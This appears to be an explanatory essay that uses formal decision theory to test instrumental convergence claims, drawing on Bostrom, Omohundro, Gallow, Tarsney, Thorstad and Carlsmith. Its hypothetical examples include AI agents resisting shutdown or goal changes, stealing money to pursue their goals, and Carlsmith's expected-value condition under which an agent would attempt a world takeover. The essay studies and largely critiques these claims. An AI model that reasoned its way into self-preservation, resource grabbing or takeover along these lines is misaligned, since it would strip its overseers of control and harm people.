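# Testing claims about rational agents with formal decision theory

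## The claims and the tools used to test them

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a standard example. A highly intelligent machine whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, still have reason to protect itself and acquire as much matter and energy as it could, because it could calculate more digits by running longer and on more hardware. Researchers can use decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to test whether claims like this are true, and for which agents.

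Intuition is a poor guide to these claims. The computer scientist Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument for self-preservation, while adults in his lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. Both reactions may owe more to the person than to the argument. People usually value their own survival for its own sake, so someone who imagines being the pi machine gives it a fear of death that it need not have, while someone who pictures a pocket calculator assumes the machine is just as passive. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into things that lack them, and he thinks an artificial mind could have motives less like ours than an alien's, since the alien would at least have evolved.

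In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow finds the same habit in less obvious places. People often say that resources would cost a superintelligent machine very little. But a cost is something an agent does not want, so whoever says this has already assumed something about what the machine wants. Perhaps the pi machine would rather not take time away from its calculations. Formal analysis can also produce results that few people would guess without it. Gallow describes a game in which an agent either takes a safe option, which ends the game, or plays Russian roulette and, if it survives, faces the same choice again. Under his assumptions about randomly drawn goals, the agent is much more likely to play than to stay safe, because playing opens up more choices later.

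### The original claims

Bostrom credits the idea to two papers by Omohundro. In one of them, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to prevent that. It would play less chess if someone changed its goals so that it also valued checkers, so it will resist the change. It also has a reason to improve itself, because a better search algorithm would help it in every future game. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and that a goal concerned only with chess gives it no reason not to rob a bank to get the money.

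Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the 2008 paper, lists three exceptional cases in which an agent would alter its own goals. In the first, the agent's goal is about the content of its own goals. In the second, storing a rarely used part of its goals takes more resources than that part is worth. In the third, the agent gains by visibly acquiring a taste for revenge, because the threat of revenge deters attackers.

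Bostrom's version is more cautious. He lists five things that would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, and attaches conditions to each.

*Self-preservation* helps an agent whose goal extends into the future, because the agent can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. But a program that can copy itself may place little value on any particular copy, as long as something with its goals carries on. Bostrom therefore regards *goal preservation* as in a sense more fundamental than survival. He too lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal so that others will make deals with it.

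*Cognitive enhancement* tends to improve decisions, but thinking uses resources, and an agent with reliable advisers may need to do less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself and digests part of its brain. *Better technology* means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, but the agent must weigh that gain against the resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it.

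The boldest of the five claims concerns *resources*. Bostrom argues that self-replicating space probes would make distant matter so easy to collect that even an agent with modest aims might keep collecting it. An agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could always use a few more resources to check that there really were 32, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. He grants that an agent without such technology, or one whose rivals already hold everything within reach, might not find expansion worthwhile.

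Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but filing one serves most people's goals, if only by avoiding trouble. The claim is about what an agent would do if it reasoned well from its goals, regardless of what it feels.

### Why goals count as arbitrary

These claims concern "a wide range" of final goals, so testing them requires a view about which goals an agent could have. Bostrom's view, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is equally useful whatever the final goal.

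A natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is worth wanting, and would then want it. One reply draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom thinks the thesis survives even if Hume was wrong. An agent might grasp the moral truth and be moved by it, but have stronger desires that conflict with it. Or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty a full understanding of morality requires. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning is the ability that matters for predicting what an agent will do.

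The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which goals are possible, and it does not imply that they are equally probable. Gallow treats a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, but only for the sake of argument. He thinks it is fair to worry that training a system for a task might make it more likely to want that task than any alternative. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, draws a more modest conclusion, that a system's skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. This leaves open how probable each possible goal is.

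### A small decision with numbers

Suppose the pi machine has one day left to run. It can keep calculating on its own computer, which yields 2 million digits, or spend part of the day trying to gain use of a second computer. If the attempt fails, the machine ends the day with 1 million digits. If the attempt succeeds, the machine can then either run both computers and end with 5 million digits or leave the second one idle and end with 1 million.

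An *outcome* is a complete result of the agent's choices, described in as much detail as the model allows. The three outcomes in this model are 1, 2 and 5 million digits. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent wants it. The machine's utility is the number of digits in millions, so the outcomes have utilities 1, 2 and 5. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The machine's credence that an attempt would succeed is 0.5.

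A *decision tree* is a diagram of successive choices and chance events, ending in outcomes. The tree here begins with the choice between keeping on and seeking the second computer. Seeking it leads to the chance event, and success leads to the second choice. A strategy specifies in advance what the agent will do at every choice in the tree. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes.

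| Strategy | 1 million digits | 2 million digits | 5 million digits | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep calculating | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seek the second computer and use it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Seek the second computer and leave it idle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column gives each strategy's *expected utility*, the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences given that strategy. In symbols, for an act or strategy A,

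EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, u(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the agent's credence in o given A. For the second row this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. Expected utility theory tells an agent to choose whatever has the highest expected utility, so the machine should go after the second computer.

Whether the machine should seek a second computer depends on its credence that the attempt would succeed, even though the computer would be equally useful to have at any credence. If that credence were 0.2, seeking would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, less than the 2 it gets by carrying on, so it should carry on. The two options are worth the same at a credence of 0.25, and above that, seeking is better.

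Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires maximising expected utility. Tarsney points out that expected utility theory is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so it constrains how an agent gets from goals to choices but not what its final goals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two uses of the theory, as an account of how people should decide and as an account of how they do. A calculation like the one above is an example of the first use, so it predicts an actual machine's behaviour only if the machine chooses in roughly this way.

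The numbers 1, 2 and 5 are partly a matter of convention. Multiply every utility by a positive number a and add a constant b, and every expected utility changes in the same way:

Σ P_A(o) × (a × u(o) + b) = a × EU(A) + b,

because the probabilities P_A(o) add up to 1. If one act had a higher expected utility than another before the change, it still does. With a = 10 and b = 7, the three strategies score 27, 37 and 17 instead of 2, 3 and 1, and the machine chooses as before. A negative a would reverse every preference and turn a lover of digits into a hater of them.

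A modeller can therefore pick a convenient scale. If we subtract 1 from each utility and divide by 4, the worst outcome gets 0, the middle one gets 0.25 and the best gets 1. The middle utility equals the credence at which the machine switched because, on a scale from 0 to 1, the utility of a middling outcome is the lowest chance of the best outcome (with the worst as the alternative) that the agent would accept in exchange for it. So the spacing of the utilities carries information about the agent. If we raise the middle utility from 2 to 4 on the original scale, the machine still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but keeping on now scores 4 against 3 for seeking, so the machine keeps on.

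### Two kinds of probability

So far the only probabilities have been the machine's own credences. Most claims about convergence need a second set, because they concern what an agent would *probably* do when we do not know what it wants. This second set is the *goal distribution*, the modeller's probability distribution over the utility functions the agent might have. Gallow uses P for the agent's credences about the world and Q for our probabilities about the agent's desires. Tarsney likewise calls the utility function "randomly generated" to capture our ignorance of it, though the agent in his model is certain that its utilities will not change.

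Suppose we think there is a 0.7 chance that the machine wants as many digits as possible, as above, and a 0.3 chance that it only wants to reach 2 million. The second goal gives the three outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 1. With a credence of 0.5 in success, a machine with the first goal seeks the second computer (an expected utility of 3 against 2), while a machine with the second goal keeps calculating (1 against 0.5). Our probability that the machine seeks the computer is therefore 0.7. If the machine's credence in success is instead 0.2 and our probabilities for its goals stay the same, neither kind of machine seeks the computer, so our probability that it does so drops to 0.

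The two should be kept separate by letting each possible agent choose by its own utilities and credences, and only then adding up the probabilities of the goals that lead to each choice. Averaging the possible utility functions and working out what an agent with the average would do merges the two and can give wrong predictions. In the case with credence 0.5, the averaged utilities of the three outcomes are 0.7, 1.7 and 3.8. Seeking scores 2.25 against 1.7 for keeping on, so the prediction is that the machine will certainly seek, although three machines in ten would not. The prediction also depends on the scale of the utilities. Rewriting the second goal's utilities as 0, 10 and 10 changes no choice that any machine would make, but the averages become 0.7, 4.4 and 6.5. Keeping on then scores 4.4 against 3.6 for seeking, which reverses the prediction.

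### What a test can deliver

The first step in testing a claim about rational agents is to state it exactly, including which agents and situations it covers. The tester then chooses a model of the agent and its decision, and a range of goals, with a distribution over them if the claim is about what is likely. The next step is to prove or compute what agents with those goals would choose. The last is to check whether the real system in question resembles the model.

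Sometimes the result is a proof. Tarsney proves, for instance, that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose one position in a decision tree than another if the first makes available every lottery that the second does, plus others. The conclusion of such a theorem is guaranteed only where its assumptions hold.

A test can also produce a counterexample. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind or hoard resources would only delay the milk, so the agent has no reason to do either. This refutes the claim that *every* rational agent would pursue those things in every situation. It does not refute the claim that most would, and Gallow does not claim that it does.

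Such a test is often most useful when it reveals a missing premise. *AI prediction case study 5*, an essay on Omohundro's paper, separates two claims in his thesis, that a generic AI design *could* end up with the drives and that it very likely *would*. According to the essay, the paper provides strong evidence for the weaker claim, but the stronger one needs more assumptions. The chess robot example shows how a harmless-looking goal can lead to resistance and theft. Predicting what AI systems will probably do also requires assumptions about how common such goals are among the systems people build, and how often those systems will face a decision in which resistance or theft is the best available means.

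## Stating the claim so that it can be proved or refuted

Bostrom states instrumental convergence in one sentence, which infers what agents will do from what would help them. He claims that having certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a "wide range" of goals and circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Anyone who wants to test the thesis has to choose which of these two claims to test, and replace "wide range", "likely" and "many" with definite terms.

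### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Gallow names the two halves separately. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. He denies that the usefulness of these things implies that agents will pursue them, and uses himself as a counterexample. A billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Likewise, the pi machine could have used a second computer, but it was right not to seek one when its credence in success was only 0.2.

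The phrase "will be incentivised" obscures the difference between what would help a machine and what it will do. Someone may argue that a machine will be incentivised to gain resources, meaning that resources would help it, and then conclude that it will probably go after them. Only the conclusion predicts behaviour. Gallow calls this way of arguing a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then relying on a bolder one.

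Talk of "reasons" can mislead in a similar way. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reconstructs Bostrom's argument from the widely accepted view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. If I want to stay dry, I have a reason to put up my umbrella, but I may have a stronger reason to keep both hands free to carry a child. Similarly, almost every agent could have *a* reason to acquire resources while very few acquire any, because their other reasons weigh more. Sharadin himself objects that the argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and he argues that two leading accounts of promotion undermine it. An expected utility model instead compares an act's score with the scores of the alternatives, which takes all the agent's reasons into account at once.

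Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's sentence where Gallow does and adds a third claim. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

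Thorstad uses the example of robbing a bank to separate Goal Realization from Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has no such reasons not to steal, since its only goal is chess. The two examples are consistent because the agents have different goals. Thorstad's example shows that the usefulness of money does not settle whether an agent will steal it, which also depends on the agent's other goals.

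The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on how much power agents will seek. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he pursues money. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most of us. Showing that agents will seek *some* power is therefore far from showing that they will seek a catastrophic amount. Thorstad also quotes several later authors who state instrumental convergence only as a claim about usefulness, so both remaining steps need separate arguments.

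### Filling in the blanks

"Rational agents would seek X" leaves at least six things unspecified: which agents, which goals, which situations, what the alternative to seeking X is, how likely the agents are to seek it, and how much of it they would seek. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) specifies several of these for an extreme case, an AI system that tries to take over the world. Carlsmith thinks the framework also applies to milder behavior, such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown.

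His conditions on the *agent* go beyond intelligence. It must be able to plan, and its behaviour in the given case must result from planning. It must stick to its plan well enough to carry it out, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. And the plan in question must be among those it considers.

The agent's *goals* must be at least partly about outcomes in the world, and they must extend far enough into the future. For example, taking over the world doesn't help an agent get coffee within five minutes if nobody can take over the world that quickly.

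Carlsmith compares the agent's favourite takeover plan with its favourite plan of any other kind, which he calls the "best benign alternative". He treats the choice as roughly a matter of expected value, with five ingredients. Let N be the value the agent places on the best benign alternative, S the value of the situation after a successful takeover, I the disvalue of what it would have to do on the way there, F the value of a failed attempt and p its credence in success. The attempt is then worthwhile if

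p × (S − I) + (1 − p) × F > N.

Suppose that S is 1, I is 0.1, F is 0.1 and N is 0.6. The agent should make the attempt only if p is above 0.625. If we make the benign alternative more attractive by raising N to 0.8, p has to exceed 0.875. In both cases the agent would prefer success to the alternative (0.9 against 0.6 or 0.8), so a claim about usefulness would be true of both.

The comparison also has to use the version of X that the agent can actually get. Carlsmith points out that you might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but if you can only take it over by destroying it with nuclear weapons, you would get a wasteland. An agent may also want several things. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about spending the next week with their family and about making one paperclip. They could take over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists, but this would mean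 a month away from home. Staying home and being slightly less sure about the paperclip seems better.

### How strong is the claim?

Suppose an agent must choose one of n acts, including X, and we have a distribution over its goals. Claims that its goals "favour" X can then differ greatly in strength.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Some goals favour X | A proof that no goal does |
| The agent chooses X more often than 1 time in n | A probability of 1/n or less |
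| The agent chooses X more often than Y | A probability no higher than Y's |
| The agent chooses X more often than not | A probability of 1/2 or less |
| The agent almost surely chooses X | Any probability below 1 |
| All goals favour X | A single goal that does not |

In a one-off choice between two acts, the claims in the top and bottom rows are hardly worth testing. Gallow proves that whenever two acts A and B give outcomes different probabilities, infinitely many possible desires favour A over B and infinitely many favour B over A. If the probabilities differ, some set of outcomes is more probable given A than given B. An agent that wants only an outcome in that set prefers A, and an agent that wants only to avoid the set prefers B. An agent could hold either desire with infinitely many different strengths. So for nearly every pair of acts, some goals favour A over B, but not all do.

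The proof assumes a one-off choice. When an act leads to further choices, what happens later depends on what the agent wants, so nearly every goal can favour the same act. For example, an agent might be offered either a ticket that pays out prize a, b or c with equal probability, or the option to pick one of the three. Any agent that is not indifferent between the prizes would rather pick.

The phrase "more often than Y" needs care because *preferring* X to Y is different from *choosing* X more often than Y when other acts are available. Suppose the agent can take prize a, prize b, prize c or the ticket. If its utilities for the prizes are independent random draws from the same bell curve, it is just as likely to prefer the ticket to prize a as the reverse, and the same goes for b and c. But the ticket's expected utility is an average of the prizes' utilities, so it can't exceed the highest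 of them. An agent that cares which prize it gets will therefore never choose the ticket when all four options are available. Gallow makes this point with a more general example, but notes that the example is what he calls a small-world decision, in which two acts can lead to the same outcome. In a grand-world decision, each outcome also records which act the agent took, so an agent that enjoys surprises may choose the ticket.

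The discrepancy can also go in the opposite direction. Gallow describes a choice among three acts in which the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, although it is equally likely to prefer either member of any pair. The first act's probability exceeds the 1-in-3 standard, but the agent will still more likely than not choose another act.

With more acts available, an act can be less likely overall and still be likelier than any other. Suppose there are ten, and the agent chooses X with probability 0.19 and each of the other nine with probability 0.09. X is then more than twice as likely as any other act, and almost twice as likely as it would be if the agent chose uniformly at random. But the agent does something else 81% of the time. Gallow compares this with asking him to pick a number between one and one billion. He is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034,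 because people like round numbers, but he is still not at all likely to say it.

The probability that should count as "likely" depends on the purpose of the test. We usually want a probability above one half to predict what an agent will do, but a lower one may be enough to justify worry. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

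### Three exact definitions

Tarsney offers three definitions of convergence, all for choices between two options. He applies them to rankings of the positions an agent might reach in a decision tree, such as by how much power each confers. His random agent has a goal distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals and gives probability zero to complete indifference. The agent maximises expected utility and picks at random when options tie.

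A ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that leads to the higher-ranked position as the one that leads to the lower-ranked position. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. These requirements apply to every pair of positions that the ranking puts in order and every goal distribution that meets the conditions, so a single counterexample refutes a claim of convergence.

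The three prizes supply an easy case at each level. The figures assume that the agent never values two prizes exactly equally.

| First option | Second option | Probability of choosing the second |
|---|---|---|
| Prize a | Prize b | 1/2 |
| Prize a | Free choice of a, b or c | 5/6 |
| Ticket for a, b or c with equal chances | Free choice of a, b or c | 1 |

In the first row, neither option has an advantage, as weak convergence allows. In the second, the agent's favourite is b or c with probability 2/3, and it then takes the free choice. With probability 1/3 its favourite is a, which it can get either way, so it takes the free choice half the time. The probability that it takes the free choice is therefore 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. In the third row, the agent always takes the free choice.

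Absolute convergence is still slightly weaker than a claim about "all goals", because an agent that did not care which prize it got might take the ticket. Tarsney's random agent has probability zero of being indifferent in this way, and he thinks a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent.

These definitions are exact, but they leave out some of what people want to know. Strict convergence requires only a probability above one half, so 50.1% is enough. Because the definitions compare two options at a time, we cannot infer from them what an agent would choose from a menu of ten. For example, the ticket tied with each prize individually but lost to all three together.

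### When the definition does the work

A claim can also be precise but uninformative. Gallow notes that if we define "power" as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is useful by definition, since a cost-free ability never makes you worse off. But cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, and this gives us no reason to expect superintelligent machines to pursue either. His examples suggest a test. If an argument about X works just as well with something silly in place of X, we learn nothing about X from it.

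Another drawback of this definition is that it makes power relative to the agent's ends. If we do not know what a machine wants, we do not know what its power would look like, or whether more power for the machine would mean less for us. Some writers instead define power as having more options. This makes the claim informative, but it might then be false, because more options take longer to consider and having more of them than other people may cause resentment.

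Tarsney replies to Gallow's complaint. He defines power, roughly, as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, a definition that does not depend on what the agent wants. He admits that his first results are elementary but thinks they are informative, partly because they imply that an agent may give something up or run risks to gain power. Suppose the best lottery available to an agent now has an expected utility of 0.5, and the best one in a more powerful position has 0.6. If the agent tries to reach that position, it has a probability r of ending up with an outcome worth 0. It should try if (1 − r) × 0.6 > 0.5, which means r must be below 1/6. Tarsney also argues that survival and free information are, with some idealisation, special cases of power in his sense, so a simple theorem about power can support several claims that people usually argue for separately.

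Tarsney fairly draws a comparison with I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, which is worth knowing even though information is almost never free. Tarsney's reply succeeds for definitions like his, but it does not rescue the definition Gallow attacked. Tarsney more or less grants this when he notes that Gallow's version depends on the agent's particular ends. The reply also does not close the gap between having and pursuing, because we still have to find out how large r is.

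### A loose claim rewritten

Here is one fully specified version of the claim that almost any rational agent would seek more computing power.

*An agent maximises expected utility and has one day left to run. It can keep calculating, which yields 2 million digits of pi for certain, or make one attempt to gain use of a second computer for the day. Its credence that the attempt would succeed is 0.5. Failure leaves it with 1 million digits, and success lets it choose between 5 million and 1 million. If its utilities for these three outcomes come from a goal distribution that makes every strict ranking of them equally likely and rules out ties, then it makes the attempt with a probability greater than one half.*

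Three of the six rankings put 1 million digits above 2 million, and an agent with any of these makes the attempt. Two rankings put 2 million first, and those agents keep calculating. An agent with the remaining ranking, which is 5 million, then 2 million, then 1 million, makes the attempt only if it values 2 million digits less than an even chance of 5 million or 1 million. If q is the proportion of these agents that make the attempt, the overall probability of an attempt is 1/2 + q/6. The claim is therefore true if q is above zero, a premise missing from the loose version.

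The result supports the loose claim less than it seems to. Even if the attempt had no chance of success, half of these agents would still make it, because they prefer 1 million digits to 2 million and wasting part of the day gets them 1 million. The prospect of a second computer changes the choice only of agents with the last ranking, which adds at most 1/6 to the share that make the attempt. A modeller who thinks it absurd to give so much weight to agents that want fewer digits can now object specifically to the goal distribution.

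Bad formulations tend to be easy to spot. In some, the argument establishes one claim but the conclusion needs another, which Thorstad calls "premise shifting". He thinks this happens when people cite theorems about agents avoiding shutdown as evidence that agents would set out to disempower humanity. Other formulations refer to "most goals" without specifying how probable each goal is. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a joke from Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, so this car probably won't work. Car makers do not arrange parts at random. Similarly, if developers can select an AI system's goals well enough, knowing what most possible goals favour tells us little about that system. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether they can.

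It is also a bad sign when nobody can say what would count against the claim. Sharadin rightly notes that one odd goal does not refute a thesis about a "wide range" of goals. Whoever asserts the thesis should therefore say how many such goals would refute it, or how probable a set of them would have to be.

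## Choosing what rationality requires of the agent

The exact version of the claim about computing power began "An agent maximises expected utility". This assumes that the agent's preferences fit together in a certain way, that its beliefs obey certain rules, and that it plans ahead in a particular way. A real system may satisfy only some of these assumptions, so a tester needs to know which ones a result depends on.

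Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that, for predicting behaviour, it is enough that the agent chooses *as if* it had credences and utilities and maximised expected utility, whether or not it does any calculation. The usual grounds for modelling an agent this way are *representation theorems*, mathematical results showing that if an agent's preferences fit a certain pattern, then some utility function would produce exactly those preferences.

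### Four conditions on preferences

The best-known representation theorem comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work. It concerns preferences between lotteries and has four conditions, or axioms.

*Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.

*Transitivity* means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.

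*Independence* says that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, as long as the lotteries are otherwise identical. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

*Continuity* requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who violates this requirement. This person prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

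Completeness and transitivity only produce a ranking, and any numbers in the right order will represent it. Expected utility also depends on the spacing of the numbers, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If we change the 5 to 10, the four outcomes keep their ranking, but the second lottery's average rises to 5 and it comes out ahead. With independence and continuity added, the agent's preferences between lotteries also determine the spacing. The theorem then gives a utility function that is unique except for the choice of scale and zero point.

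The axioms constrain the pattern of preferences and leave their content free, so no conclusion about power, survival or resources follows from them alone.

### Where the credences come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in each lottery as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both the agent's credences and its utilities from its preferences. His framework separates acts, which the agent controls, from states of the world, which it doesn't. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the framework with a decision about whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Each act combines with each state to give an outcome, such as life on a boat with storm damage.

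We can compare an agent's credences in two states by offering the same prize on each. If they would rather bet on the boat being seaworthy than on it not being seaworthy, we infer that they think it is probably seaworthy. Given enough such comparisons, Savage's axioms yield a single credence function and a utility function. But the agent must have preferences even about absurd acts, such as one that would bring storm damage only if the boat were seaworthy. The prize must also be worth the same to the agent in either state.

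Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, avoids the absurd acts but gives a weaker result. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent ranks them by how much it would welcome the news that they were true. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) points out that preferences in this framework do not determine a single probability function. The agent must also have credences about its own acts. Some philosophers think such credences make no sense, while others think deliberation often needs them.

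### A money pump

One argument for the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money and get nothing in return. Gustafsson retells a story from the 1950s in which a dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first offers more prestige for only slightly less salary. But they prefer C to A, because C pays much more than A. They start with A and pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. They now have the contract they started with and are $60 poorer.

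A candidate who knew about all three trades in advance could avoid this. They would see that accepting B leads to paying for A, and they would stop at C because they prefer it to A. Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, which works on people who look ahead. The dean announces that he will first offer to let the candidate keep A for $20, and that the meeting will end if they accept. If they refuse, he will offer B, and if they refuse that, C. A candidate who refuses everything keeps A for free.

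The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer they would take C over A. So at the middle offer they would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay, even though they could have kept A for nothing.

### Would capable agents avoid exploitation?

Omohundro, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky, used cases like this to argue about AI. In Bales's reconstruction, a series of trades can lead an agent that violates the axioms into a sure loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and competent systems do not accept sure losses, so advanced systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

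Bales rejects this argument, first disputing its claim that every violation leads to a sure loss. Nobody has found a money pump that works against agents who violate continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk. This may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it does not suffer a sure loss.

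Competence also doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid sure losses. Company boards face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bales admits that this example is only suggestive, but he offers an explanation for why such boards survive. An inconsistency does no harm until someone finds it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. A swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying. Removing every inconsistency also takes computation and effort that developers could use to improve a system's other abilities, such as understanding the stock market. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits.

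Bales's most damaging objection is that the conclusion would be uninformative even if it were true. Suppose an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to be caught in a money pump, but it may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. In general, we can give utility 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else, and then any behaviour maximises expected utility. The grand-world outcomes introduced earlier make this especially easy, because they record which act the agent took. Assuming that an agent maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless we limit the utility functions it might have.

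A weaker argument remains. Bales thinks pressure for competence may push systems *towards* maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face and in which someone might actually exploit them. How far it pushes them is an empirical question.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) raises a different objection to the argument. People often cite theorems to show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. According to Thornley, no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

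Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent that neither prefers A to B nor B to A may be indifferent, or it may have a *preferential gap*. We can tell which by making one option slightly better. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, an extra dollar in one will make you prefer that pot. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

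An agent with such a gap could be exploited, but nothing forces it to make all the trades that would leave it worse off. Suppose you swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but together they leave you a dollar worse off. Thornley suggests that an agent with gaps could follow a policy of never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar. He proves that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows the coming trades and can reason backwards, the policy protects it without ever making it act against a preference.

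Gustafsson objects that when you hold the album, the egg is gone. Your earlier chance to keep it is a sunk cost and should not affect your choice between the remaining options. This is a serious objection to calling such a policy *rational*, but it matters less for predicting what a capable machine will do, because a machine could follow the policy even if it is irrational. Bales is also interested in prediction, but suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds. Thornley is right at least that a system can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences.

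Gaps in an agent's preferences make it harder to predict how the agent will respond to small advantages. If an agent is indifferent between using one computer and using two, a slight improvement to the second computer will make it use both. If it has a gap between the two options, the same improvement may change nothing. Some arguments conclude that an agent would seek more of something because even a little more would be better for it. These arguments may fail if the agent has incomplete preferences.

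### Agents that weigh risk

Many people also violate independence. They prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery that gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected utility maximiser has both preferences, because the two comparisons differ only in the 89% chance that both options share, which gives $1 million in the first comparison and nothing in the second.

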